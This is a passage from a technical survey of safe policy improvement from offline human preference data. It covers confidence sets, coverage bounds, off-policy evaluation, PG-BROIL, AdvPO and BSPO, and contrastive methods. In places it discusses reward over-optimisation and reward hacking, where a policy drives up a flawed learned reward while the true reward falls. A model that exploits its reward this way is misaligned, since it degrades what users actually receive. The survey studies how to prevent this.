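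Their theorem leaves the constant in ζ unspecified, but their proof implies that ζ = ln(2e · M/δ) is enough. In the example with 100 comparisons, M is about 200, which gives ζ ≈ 10 for δ = 0.05. The confidence set widens to [−0.50, 1.36], so we can no longer tell which response is better. If B kept winning 60% of the time, the general method would need about 585 comparisons to exclude a tie, compared with about 95 for the usual interval, even though this problem has only one unknown number.

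### Choosing a policy under the least favourable reward

The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, called FREEHAND, uses the confidence set in three steps when the dynamics are known:

1. Fit the reward r̂ to the labels by maximum likelihood.
2. Form the set R(D) of all reward functions that fit nearly as well.
3. Choose the policy that solves

maximise over π: min over r in R(D) of [ J(π; r) − E_{τ∼μ}[r(τ)] ].

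Here J(π; r) is the expected return of π under reward r, τ is a whole episode and μ is a reference distribution over episodes, which the user can take from the recorded data or the baseline policy. Zhan and colleagues subtract the reference term because the labels only constrain differences in reward between episodes. Without it, the minimum could come from a reward function that gives every episode a very low score, which wouldn't help determine which policy is better.

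If μ is the baseline's own distribution, the objective is the worst-case gain over the baseline. Petrik and colleagues used this objective for recorded rewards, but with uncertainty about the environment instead of the reward. By the same argument as before, the policy's true performance is at least the baseline's whenever the true reward is in R(D). The true reward is in R(D) with probability at least 1 − δ if the assumed preference formula is correct and the class of reward functions contains the true one.

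This argument does not require any condition on coverage. If the data contain little information about a new behaviour, some reward function in R(D) will score it badly, and the algorithm will stay with the baseline. Coverage determines how much the algorithm can improve on the baseline.

The improvement theorem compares the returned policy π̂ with any target policy π_tar:

J(π_tar) − J(π̂) ≤ C · κ · √( c · ln(M/δ) / n ),

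where c is a constant. The factor κ measures how little information the labels carry when the rewards are far apart. With the logistic function, it is about 5 if returns range from 0 to 1, about 150 if they range from 0 to 5 and about 22,000 if they range from 0 to 10. The number of comparisons needed grows with κ². When one episode is vastly better than another, nearly everybody prefers it, and the labels barely show whether the difference is 8 or 10.

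The factor C measures coverage. For a candidate reward r, write e(τ, τ′) for its error in the difference between the rewards of two episodes. Then C is the largest value, over all the reward functions in the class, of

(average of e, with τ from π_tar and τ′ from μ) / √(average of e² over recorded pairs),

or zero if that value is negative. C is small when any reward function that fits the recorded pairs must also be roughly right about the target. It needs to be finite only for the policy that the user hopes to match, which is called single-policy coverage. The data need not include every possible behaviour.

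Zhan and colleagues note that the search in step 3 is computationally hard in general. They suggest replacing the strict limit on likelihood with a penalty and training the policy and the reward against each other by gradient steps. Estimating the reference term from a sample of n episodes also adds an error that shrinks as 1/√n, so the guarantee weakens from "no worse" to "at most slightly worse".

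### What unknown dynamics do to the guarantee

When the dynamics are unknown, the algorithm also builds a confidence set of transition probabilities and takes the minimum over both sets. The bound gains a second term,

H · r_max · C_P · √( c · ln(H · M_P/δ) / n ),

where H is the number of steps, r_max is the largest possible return, and C_P and M_P are the coverage factor and bracketing number for the transitions.

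This term remains even when the target is the baseline, because the algorithm computes the new policy's return in a pessimistic model of the environment but takes the reference term from the real distribution of episodes. The baseline can therefore appear to lose against the reference, so the guarantee includes a margin that grows with the length of the task.

Calculating the baseline's return in the same pessimistic model would make its gain exactly zero again and restore the guarantee of no loss. This requires access to the baseline policy, because recorded episodes alone do not show how it would behave in a different environment.

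### Why whole episodes have to be covered

Methods that learn from recorded rewards can often combine evidence from different episodes. If one episode shows that an action is good at step 1 and another shows that it is good at step 2, an algorithm can infer that taking it at both steps is good. Comparisons of whole episodes may not allow this inference.

Zhan and colleagues prove this with an example whose essential part has two steps and two actions, a and b. The dataset contains only the sequences "a then b" and "b then a". In one possible world, action a earns a reward of 1 at each step and b earns 0. In the other, the rewards are reversed. Both sequences have a return of 1 in both worlds, so each is equally likely to be preferred in any comparison, and the labels have the same distribution in both worlds.

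The best policy takes action a twice in the first world and b twice in the second, for a return of 2. The wrong choice returns 0. No algorithm can tell the worlds apart, so in one of them its average return is at least 1 below the best policy's, however many labels it has. Recorded step-by-step rewards would identify the world after a single episode. Keeping a recorded sequence is the safe choice here because its return is certain to be 1.

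The data in this example cover each action at each step but lack the combination. These two kinds of coverage can differ greatly even when every combination is possible. In the earlier importance-sampling example, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities was 4 at each step but about a million over a ten-step episode.

A second lower bound shows that dependence on this whole-episode ratio is unavoidable in general. If the ratio is at most K, there are problems in which every algorithm has an expected loss of at least about √((K − 1)/n) once n is large. FREEHAND's bound depends on K and n in nearly the same way. The loss can be much smaller if the reward has a simple structure, such as a linear function of a few features, because comparisons of some episodes then provide information about others.

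Pessimism is also needed when the reward is linear and each episode has one step. Zhu and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges, but only in the directions that the recorded pairs compare. They construct cases in which the policy that picks the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average at every sample size n above one. In the same cases, the loss of a pessimistic version shrinks as 1/√n. An action compared only once may win by luck and receive a very high fitted reward, which extra labels on other actions do not correct.

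### How quickly the error can fall

The 1/√n rate is the worst case, and the error can fall much faster in a particular problem with a clear best action. In the earlier example where B truly wins 45% of comparisons, choosing whichever action wins the majority picks B by mistake in 26% of datasets with ten comparisons, 13% with 100 and less than 0.1% with 1,000.

Chen and Tan prove that this exponential decline extends to many states and actions with a linear reward. Their algorithm, RL-LOW, first limits the win rate p of each compared pair to the range that the known bound on rewards allows, then converts it into an estimated reward difference, ln(p/(1 − p)). When two actions were never compared directly, it adds the differences along a chain of comparisons, so the estimate for A against C is the sum of those for A against B and B against C. If several chains connect the same two actions,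 RL-LOW weights them to minimise the variance of the estimate. It then returns the action with the highest estimated reward in each state.

For large enough n, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most

exp( −n / (C_up · H_v) ),

where C_up is a constant and H_v measures the hardness of the problem. In the case of two actions, H_v is 1 divided by the square of the reward difference, so halving the difference quadruples the data needed. A lower bound of the same form shows that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on H_v in general. If B wins 49% of comparisons instead of 45%, the majority rule still chooses B in about 25% of datasets with 1,000 comparisons.

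The theorem requires that every difference of interest can be inferred from the differences between compared options. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but neither other comparisons nor the features link the two pairs, then no algorithm is guaranteed to bring its error to zero, however much data it has.

Chen and Tan ran a simulation with two states and ten actions and averaged the results over 200 runs. RL-LOW did worse than the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues on small datasets, but better with more than about 150 comparisons. This fits the theory, since RL-LOW uses no pessimism and its advantage comes only with enough data.

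The exponential rate is of limited use for safe policy improvement. It bounds the average shortfall from the best action, not the chance of falling below a baseline. A bound on that chance can be derived from it: if the baseline is worse than the best policy by g, the chance of returning a policy worse than the baseline is at most the expected shortfall divided by g. But g and H_v both depend on the true rewards, which are unknown, so a user with 500 comparisons cannot tell from the theorem whether that is enough. RL-LOW also has no option to keep the baseline when there are too few.

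### Estimating a new policy's value from old feedback

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from another policy's data, as the held-out test for recorded rewards does. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) adapts the standard estimators to rankings.

In their setting, the recorded policy produces an ordered list of K responses to each prompt, and a person ranks them by preference. With K = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. They define a policy's value as the probability that its first response is the person's favourite of the K on its list.

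The direct method fits a reward model and uses it to predict this probability for lists from the new policy. Inverse propensity scoring uses the labels themselves and averages

(probability of the list under π / probability under the recorded policy) × (1 if the first response was the favourite, otherwise 0).

This is importance sampling with agreement in place of the return. The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method's prediction and corrects its errors with the weighted labels.

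| Estimator | What has to be correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | The fitted reward model | Bias that more data may not remove |
| Inverse propensity scoring | Both policies' response probabilities, with every list possible under the recorded policy | High variance when the policies differ |
| Doubly robust | Either of the two above | Still uses the weights, so variance can be high |

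Bhargava and colleagues reduce the estimator's variance by weighting sets of responses instead of ordered lists, which they can do if people's preferences depend only on which responses they see. The estimator then replaces the yes-or-no agreement with the new policy's probability of putting the favourite first.

The paper's formula for this probability is exact only when the list contains every candidate response. Suppose the new policy gives one response a probability of 30% and another 10%, with the rest spread over other candidates. Under the formula, the less likely response comes first in 25% of the lists that contain both, but when two responses are drawn as the paper specifies, it comes first in 44% of them. The set-based estimators are therefore slightly biased for short lists unless the user substitutes the exact probability.

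The simulations used seven candidate responses and, by default, 3,000 recorded lists. When the reward model had the right form, the set-based doubly robust estimator had the smallest error, followed by the ordinary doubly robust estimator. Plain inverse propensity scoring did worst when lists contained all seven responses, because there are 5,040 possible orders and each one is rare.

All of these are point estimates. The error bars in the experiments show variation between simulated problems, so they do not give a user with one dataset a lower bound on the new policy's value. The concentration inequality from the previous section could provide a bound for inverse propensity scoring, because that estimate is an average of independent terms with a known range. The inequality cannot provide one for the direct method, because the error in its reward model does not show up as variation between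 terms.

A bound on this value would still not show that the new policy beats the baseline, because the value compares a policy's responses only with each other. Suppose policy A chooses evenly between two excellent responses, each with reward 5. Policy B gives a mediocre response (reward 0) 95% of the time and a bad one (reward −5) 5% of the time. With lists of two, A's first response is the favourite half the time and B's is the favourite about 94% of the time. B has the higher value although its responses are much worse. A safety test needs comparisons between the two policies' responses, or a reward model that makes them comparable.

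*Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) studies an estimator for tasks with many steps. The estimator learns a reward from preferences, then uses a neural network to predict the new policy's return. The paper proves that, if the reward is smooth enough, the estimator's accuracy almost matches known results for observed rewards. The result shows how much data the method needs, but turning it into a lower bound for one dataset would require values for its constants.

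Another option is to ask for ratings. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, use scores that people give at the end of an episode, such as a patient's rating of a treatment. Ratings have an absolute level, so they avoid the problem of the missing constant. A neural network divides each rating into rewards for individual steps, which must add up to the rating and be similar in similar situations. Existing estimators can then use these rewards.

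Gao and colleagues tested the method on brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, a tutoring system for computer science students and a simulated question-answering task. They report much more accurate estimates than those from existing methods. But the division into steps is a guess, and an importance-sampling bound computed from the guessed rewards would not account for errors in that guess.

### When people do not choose as the model assumes

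A confidence set accounts for the uncertainty from having few labels, but not for errors in the preference formula. If the formula is wrong, more labels shrink the set around the wrong reward, which can increase confidence in a harmful change.

**Careless labels.** Suppose labellers press the wrong button 10% of the time, regardless of how different the responses are. A Bradley-Terry fit with unlimited data would then estimate a true difference of 0.5 as 0.40, and a difference of 5 as 2.14. The fit still ranks the two responses correctly, but it shrinks large differences far more than small ones. Consider a new policy that is better by 0.5 on 88% of prompts and worse by 5 on the other 12%. Its true average change is −0.16, but the fit would estimate a gain of 0.09.

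The remedy is to put the error rate ε into the formula:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The guarantee of Zhan and colleagues holds for any known increasing function of the reward difference, including this one. At ε = 0.1, their bound requires about 56% more comparisons than at ε = 0 for the same accuracy. The user has to know ε. Repeated labels on pairs with an obvious winner can help to estimate it.

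Pooling labels from people with different tastes creates a similar distortion. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer the new response by 1 in reward and 30% prefer the old one by 4. The new response wins about 52% of comparisons, so a single reward fitted to the pooled labels rates it slightly higher than the old one, even though its average reward across labellers is 0.5 lower.

If the dataset records who gave each label, engineers can fit a separate reward for each group. They then have to decide how to combine these rewards, but comparisons cannot show whether one person's unit of reward equals another's. A stricter rule avoids the question by requiring the new policy to be no worse than the baseline for every group. In the worst-case objective, this means taking the minimum over groups as well as over reward functions. The baseline always satisfies this rule, but the more the groups disagree,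 the less often any other policy does.

Disagreement can also produce cycles. If three labellers rank three policies as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A company that replaced its policy whenever a majority preferred the alternative could return to its original policy after three changes.

Gao and colleagues point out that a patient's satisfaction with a diabetes therapy may depend on how active the patient was that day, as well as on blood sugar. If the recorded data omit such a factor, and it differs between patients treated under the recorded policy and those treated under the new one, the fitted reward includes its effect as if the treatment had caused it. Randomising which policy each patient receives removes the systematic difference, though the labels remain noisy.

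Labellers may also judge a clip by how good its decisions were rather than by the rewards it contains. Someone watching a robot reach towards a drawer may approve of the movement even though the drawer is still shut. Such a label reflects regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best available one. Some contrastive methods build on this assumption.

Zhan and colleagues also analyse comparisons between single actions, assuming that a labeller compares two actions by the return that would follow if every later action were optimal. Their algorithm estimates these values from the comparisons and picks the action with the highest estimate in each state, so it does not need to model the environment. The factor κ now depends on the value differences between actions in one state, which can be much smaller than those between whole episodes. If the best action is clearly better than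 the rest, the data needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The guarantee requires the data to cover the states that the best policy visits and to include alternative actions there. Without that coverage, it doesn't ensure that the learned policy performs at least as well as a baseline, because the algorithm picks the highest fitted value without any pessimism.

Mistaking judgements of immediate reward for judgements of regret is more dangerous than the reverse. A reward fitted perfectly to regret-based labels would still rank whole policies correctly, because regret added up over an episode differs from return only by the best return achievable from the starting situation, which is the same for both policies. But suppose labellers look only at immediate rewards and the algorithm assumes they have considered the future. If action a earns 1 now and nothing later, while b earns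 nothing now and 5 later, most labels favour a, and the algorithm chooses it.

**Using labels without a reward model.** Inverse propensity scoring needs no formula for how people choose, so it avoids many of these errors. Bhargava and colleagues also tested their estimators on a real dataset that did not fit their reward model, and report that their findings held there too. However, the method measures how often people prefer a response and ignores by how much. The new response would therefore pass in the example with the divided labellers, where 52% of comparisons favour it but the average reward falls.

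## How do robust policy-gradient methods allow for an uncertain reward?

Robust policy-gradient methods describe which reward functions are plausible, then adjust the policy in small steps so that it does well on average and not too badly under the least favourable ones. This procedure works with neural networks and is simpler than the worst-case search of Zhan and colleagues, which is too hard to carry out exactly in large problems. In that search, one reward function in the confidence set can also rule out a policy change, however poorly that function explains the labels compared with the others. Javed, Brown and colleagues developed the main example of a robust policy-gradient method, PG-BROIL, for simulated robots and games (*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, 2021).

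### Many rewards that fit the same labels

PG-BROIL needs a list of plausible rewards, which it gets from Bayesian inference. The user starts with a prior, P(r), which states how probable each reward function is before anyone sees the labels. The labels then turn the prior into a posterior:

P(r | D) ∝ P(r) · ∏ σ( r(τ⁺) − r(τ⁻) ).

The product runs over the recorded pairs, where τ⁺ is the preferred episode and τ⁻ is the other one. Suppose two reward functions are equally probable at first and the dataset holds three comparisons. One function gives each recorded label a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each a probability of 0.6. Their posterior probabilities are then 77% and 23%. A maximum-likelihood fit would discard the second function, even though it is still plausible.

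There are usually too many reward functions to list, so researchers sample them with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler proposes a small random change to the current reward function. It accepts the change if the posterior probability rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new posterior probability divided by the old one. Over a long run, it visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability.

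Older Bayesian methods had to find the best policy for every proposed reward, which could take hours or days for a complex task. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* by using preferences between recorded demonstrations. Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to summarise what happens in a game as a short list of features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so testing a proposed reward only requires recalculating each demonstration's total reward. A laptop can draw 100,000 samples of the reward function in five minutes. An earlier version, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), covered five Atari games and named safe policy improvement as a future use.

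### Combining the average with the worst cases

Let r₁ to r_N be the sampled rewards, p₁ to p_N their probabilities, and ψᵢ the policy's performance under rᵢ. PG-BROIL maximises

λ · (mean of ψ) + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α(ψ).

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average outcome over the worst 1 − α of the probability, which is the worst fifth when α = 0.8. The objective optimises only the mean when λ = 1 and only the CVaR when λ = 0. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) proposed this objective and solved it by linear programming, which works for small tasks with known dynamics.

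Performance can mean the expected return, or the gain over a baseline:

ψᵢ = J(π; rᵢ) − J(π_E; rᵢ).

Javed and colleagues use π_E to denote the demonstrator and estimate its return from the demonstrations. For safe policy improvement, the baseline policy π₀ would replace π_E.

Suppose five rewards are equally likely, and two candidate policies have the following gains over the baseline.

| Policy | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | r₅ | Mean | Worst fifth | Score at λ = 0.5 |
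|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | −7 | 3 | −7 | −2 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

X has the higher mean, but whether it scores higher than Y depends on λ. At λ = 0.5, X scores below both Y and the baseline, which scores 0. At λ = 0.8, X scores 1.0 and Y scores 0.96.

With preference data, gains over the baseline are safer to use than returns. Suppose the baseline's return is 0 under all five rewards, and we add 10 to the return of every episode under r₅. This changes no predicted label, but X's returns are now 10, 6, 4, 2 and 3, and Y's are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 10. With λ = 0.5, X scores 3.5 and Y scores 2.1, so a method that uses returns would choose X, even though X is still 7 below the baseline under r₅. The addition doesn't change the gains, so a method that uses them still chooses Y.

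Using gains also encourages the policy to copy the baseline where the reward is uncertain. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gain depends on the difference in how often the new policy and the baseline encounter each feature. When they encounter a feature equally often, its unknown weight cancels out. The policy can therefore match the baseline on features of uncertain value and depart from it where the sampled rewards agree. SPIBB also copies the baseline, but it does so for actions that are rare in the data rather than for those with uncertain rewards.

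### The policy gradient, step by step

A policy gradient is the direction in which to change a policy's parameters θ to increase its performance. For a single reward it is

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The advantage A is the expected return after taking action aₜ minus the policy's average return from that state. Following the gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. PG-BROIL adapts this to many rewards by repeating five steps:

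1. Run the current policy and record a batch of episodes.
2. Score the same episodes under every sampled reward to estimate ψ₁ to ψ_N, subtracting the baseline's returns if ψ is a gain.
3. Find the cutoff σ* that separates the worst cases from the rest. It is the value among ψ₁ to ψ_N that maximises σ − (1 / (1 − α)) · Σᵢ pᵢ · max(0, σ − ψᵢ), and the maximum equals the CVaR.
4. Give each recorded action the weight wₜ = Σᵢ pᵢ · Aᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) · ( λ + ((1 − λ) / (1 − α)) · 1[ψᵢ ≤ σ*] ), where Aᵢ is the advantage under rᵢ and the indicator 1[·] equals 1 for the worst cases and 0 otherwise.
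5. Change θ so that actions with positive weights become more likely and actions with negative weights less likely.

For policy X with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, taking σ* = −7 leaves only r₅ among the worst cases. Its factor in step 4 is 0.5 + 0.5/0.2 = 3, compared with 0.5 for each of the others. Multiplied by each reward's probability of 0.2, these factors give r₅ 60% of the total weight and the other four rewards 10% each. Training therefore concentrates on reducing the loss under r₅.

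When another reward becomes the worst case, the 60% shifts to it all at once. Javed and colleagues suspect that these jumps explain why training sometimes became unstable when λ was close to zero. They also tried the entropic risk measure, which is smooth, and got similar results.

CVaR here concerns uncertainty about the reward, not bad luck in individual episodes, because step 2 has already averaged over those.

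Step 1 is a problem for offline use because the policy has to act in the environment or a simulator after every update, even though the labels stay fixed. This matters little for a language model, which can generate responses without showing them to anyone. A hospital would have to estimate the returns from old records or a learned model of its patients, and PG-BROIL's CVaR does not account for errors in those estimates.

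*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) combines offline preferences with separate safety labels. Such labels are better suited to enforcing a limit on harm than to showing that a policy improves on a baseline.

### What the PG-BROIL experiments found

The 2021 experiments used small networks, simulated tasks and rewards built from a few hand-chosen features. In one task, a robot could take a shortcut through a grey region of unknown value. The region brought a bonus of 40 or 50 with 70% probability and a penalty of 500 with 5% probability, for an average of +5. The robot drove straight through when λ was high, partly avoided the region at λ = 0.45, and took a long detour when λ was low.

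The policy trained at λ = 0.2 did at least as well as the one trained at λ = 0 on both CVaR and the mean, and better on at least one of them, even though training at λ = 0 should have produced the best CVaR. A policy can thus fall short of its training objective even when the distribution of rewards is known exactly.

In another task, a robot had to pick up trash and stay out of a grey border. The researchers gave it three comparisons between demonstrations, too few to determine the weights of the three features: being in the grey area, being in the white area and picking up trash. The table shows averages per 100-step test episode over ten training runs.

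| Method | What it optimises | Pieces of trash | Steps in the grey border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Similarity to the demonstrated actions | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GAIL | Similarity to demonstrations, as judged by a classifier | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| RAIL | The same, with extra weight on bad episodes | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Preference-based RL | Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Bayesian REX | Mean reward of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 |
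| PG-BROIL | Mean and CVaR over the posterior | 8.4 | 0.1 |

Bayesian REX and PG-BROIL inferred the posterior in the same way, so comparing them gives the best evidence that the CVaR term helps. Under the mean reward, being in the white area scored about as high as picking up trash, so the robot gained little by doing more than staying there. Many sampled rewards gave the white area a negative weight. Staying there scored badly under those rewards, so PG-BROIL had to collect trash to improve its worst cases.

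The size of the advantage is less certain. Javed and colleagues report results for the best value of λ, 0.8, which someone without the true reward could not have picked by its results. In a further comparison in their appendix, with the same amount of training, PG-BROIL collects 9.2 pieces of trash but spends 2.0 steps in the border. It therefore did not consistently achieve the near-perfect avoidance seen in the main results.

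The researchers also trained a robot arm with five comparisons in which no demonstration entered a particular region. The labels therefore contained no information about that region, and its sampled weights ranged from −1 to +1. Their mean was positive, so Bayesian REX spent an average of 13.5 of 200 steps there, compared with 1.7 for PG-BROIL. PG-BROIL also spent slightly longer at the target, 102 steps against 94.5, but the results came from three training runs and varied widely between episodes. In the Atari game Boxing, also tested with three training runs, PG-BROIL landed 23.9 more hits than it received, while no other method had a margin above 1.7.

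All of these figures are averages, and most of the comparisons are with other learning methods. They show that hedging can help when labels leave the reward unclear, but they do not measure how often a run produces a policy worse than its baseline.

### Why a good CVaR score is not a guarantee

If ψ measures gains and the posterior is exact, a CVaR of at least zero at α = 0.95 implies a posterior probability of at least 95% that the new policy is no worse than the baseline. This probability is in one way more informative than a small δ, because it describes the policy that the user actually has. But it is an average over the rewards in the prior, whereas the guarantee with δ has to hold over repeated datasets for whatever the true reward is.

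The mixed score lacks even this meaning. At λ = 0.8, the value that worked best in the trash task, policy X scores higher than policy Y even though X has a 20% chance of being worse than the baseline. A user would have to check the CVaR separately.

If the prior leaves out the true reward, preference labels cannot add it to the posterior. For example, if a robot's reward model has three features and none involves a vase, the posterior cannot include a reward that penalises breaking one. If the model does have a vase feature but no comparison involves a vase, the posterior for that feature's weight depends only on the prior.

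The posterior also depends on the likelihood, which reflects how consistent the user assumes labellers are. Suppose that, before any labels are collected, a new policy is equally likely to be better or worse than the baseline by the same amount, and that it then wins six of ten comparisons. If the difference counts as 1 in the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the new policy is better is 88%. If the user assumes that labellers are three times as sensitive to the difference, it counts as 3 and the probability is 99.8%. The CVaR at α = 0.95 is therefore negative under the first assumption and positive under the second.

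Javed and colleagues kept 20 equally weighted reward samples from the posterior, so at α = 0.95 the worst 5% is a single reward function. If the rewards under which a policy does serious harm have a combined probability of 5%, 20 independent samples miss all of them 36% of the time. The policy can then look safe only because none of those rewards was sampled.

PG-BROIL estimates each update from a limited batch of episodes, and training may stop at a poor policy, as it seems to have done at λ = 0. The method would still return that policy, because it has no final test and no rule for going back to the baseline.

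One could easily check for some of these errors by drawing thousands of new samples from the posterior and recomputing the finished policy's CVaR. Brown and colleagues compute high-confidence bounds in this way and use them to rank policies by risk and detect reward hacking. However, new samples from the same posterior depend on the same prior and likelihood, so they cannot reveal a mistake in either.

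### AdvPO: an adversarial reward for language models

Sampling whole reward functions takes a lot of computation when the reward model has billions of parameters. A common alternative is to train an ensemble of reward models and lower the score of any response on which they disagree, but this requires keeping several large models in memory. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses one reward model and treats only its last layer as uncertain.

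That layer computes the score as r(x, y) = φ · e(x, y), where e is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, and φ is a list of weights. Their method, AdvPO, considers every φ close to the fitted weights φ̂, in the sense that

(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b².

The matrix M is the sum of e · eᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. AdvPO looks for the policy with the largest gain over a set of reference responses under the least favourable φ, minus the usual KL penalty. The worst-case gain has an exact formula:

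φ̂ · g − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

where g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The first term is the gain that the reward model predicts, and the second is a penalty for uncertainty.

Suppose there are two features and M is diagonal, with entries of 100 for the common feature and 9 for the rare one. The penalty is 0.1b for a policy whose responses have one more unit of the common feature, and 0.33b if the extra unit is of the rare feature.

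Because g is an average over all responses, changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the policy adds a unit of the rare feature on half the prompts and removes one on the other half, no error in that feature's weight can affect the policy's average reward, and AdvPO applies no penalty. A method that penalises each response separately would apply a penalty on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than such a method.

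The main theorem bounds the error in a score, not the performance of the policy. Assuming an infinitely wide network, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e) plus a constant. If the reference responses came from the initial policy π₀, the argument used for the worst-case gain in FREEHAND could turn this bound into a guarantee of improvement. The KL penalty would not prevent this, because it is zero for π₀.

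AdvPO departs from these conditions in practice. It drops the constant. Instead of calculating b from δ, Zhang and colleagues try values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b² and choose one that keeps uncertainty stable and gives a high learned reward on validation prompts. In their simulated tests, the reference responses were the preferred answers in the dataset, not responses from π₀.

The matrix M can also understate how uncertain the reward is. It counts the two responses in a pair separately, but a label depends only on the difference between them. If 1,000 pairs each compare one bulleted list with another, M contains 2,000 observations of bulleted lists and the penalty for using them is tiny, even though none of the labels show whether people like bulleted lists.

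In the simulated tests, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. Under ordinary training with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, the learned reward rose but the gold reward eventually fell. AdvPO kept the gold reward high. The researchers then trained on human preferences and compared responses from the resulting models. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and three people decided cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie.

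| AdvPO compared with | Dataset | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Assistant dialogues (200 prompts) | 31% | 49% | 20% |
| PPO | Summaries (100 prompts) | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | Assistant dialogues | 35.5% | 39.5% | 25% |
| PPO with reference responses | Summaries | 55% | 6% | 39% |

PPO with reference responses is the fairer comparison because it has the same extra information as AdvPO. AdvPO's advantage on summaries is much smaller against this baseline. If the two methods were equally good, a gap of 55 to 39 or wider in either direction would occur about one time in eight. The reported comparisons also leave out the initial model, so they do not show whether AdvPO improved on it.

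### BSPO: staying where the reward model has data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces BSPO, a method meant to keep the policy from giving responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. BSPO does not estimate how wrong the reward model might be. It adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, and this prediction serves as the behaviour policy π_b.

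A token a is supported after the preceding text s if π_b(a | s) is above zero. BSPO then calculates the value of each token as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)] if the token is supported, and Q_min otherwise,

where s′ is the text after adding the token, a′ is the policy's next token and Q_min is the lowest possible value. Unsupported tokens therefore look as bad as possible, while the values of supported responses stay the same. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages any move away from the initial model, even towards responses on which the reward model has plenty of data.

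Dai and colleagues prove that each exact update of this kind raises the policy's learned reward until no supported policy scores higher. The proof assumes that the current policy is supported. If the initial model gives unsupported responses with high scores, the first update removes them and can lower even the learned reward.

The gap between learned and true reward can be serious, as in the earlier example of a rare flawed answer that the reward model scored half a point above the sound one. If the training data contained such answers, BSPO would treat them as supported. By the theorem, it would then increase the learned reward until the policy always gave the flawed answer, and the average true reward would drop from 0.99 to 0. AdvPO would avoid this if the uncertainty penalty for switching answers exceeded half a point.

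Support is also a weak form of coverage. In practice, BSPO accepts any token with a predicted probability above 0.0001. A response with ten tokens of probability 0.001 each would pass, although that combination would occur at most once in 10³⁰ responses. The reward model's training data would almost certainly contain nothing like it.

In the experiments, the reward model was still more accurate on supported responses. Dai and colleagues collected responses during three PPO runs and compared each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of pairs with supported responses, but on only 58–62% of those with unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew as training continued. With reward models of three sizes, BSPO reached a higher gold reward than PPO, a KL penalty or an ensemble. It kept its lead when 15% of the training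 labels were wrong, although every method did worse.

BSPO worked well with thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001, but improved more slowly with a threshold of 0.0000001 or 0.001. Choosing the threshold by comparing gold rewards is possible only in a simulation.

Another test used GPT-4o instead of human judges to compare the trained models directly with the initial model. The table gives each method's win rate at two points in training.

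| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The learned reward rose throughout for all three methods, yet by step 158 PPO lost to the initial model more often than it won. BSPO kept improving, which is encouraging for this model and dataset. But BSPO does not estimate the chance of ending up worse than the initial model, so a user who saw only the learned reward could not have told BSPO's result from PPO's.

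## How do contrastive methods learn a policy without a reward model, and are they safe?

PG-BROIL, AdvPO and BSPO are designed to limit the damage from an inaccurate reward model. Contrastive methods instead train the policy directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model. They raise the probability of the preferred behaviour relative to the rejected one. This is supervised learning on fixed data, so the policy does not have to act in its environment or generate responses during training. Misleading labels can still produce a worse policy, because the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward estimate.

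### From regret to a loss on clips

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduces CPL, a method for tasks with many steps. CPL assumes that labellers judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones, rather than by its return.

Write Q*(s, a) for the expected return after action a in state s if every later action is optimal, and V*(s) for the best expected return from s. The optimal advantage, A* = Q* − V*, is zero for the best action and negative for the others. Adding it up over a clip gives minus the regret. For a preferred clip τ⁺ and a rejected clip τ⁻, the preference model is

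P(τ⁺ preferred to τ⁻) = σ( Σₜ γᵗ A*(sₜ⁺, aₜ⁺) − Σₜ γᵗ A*(sₜ⁻, aₜ⁻) ).

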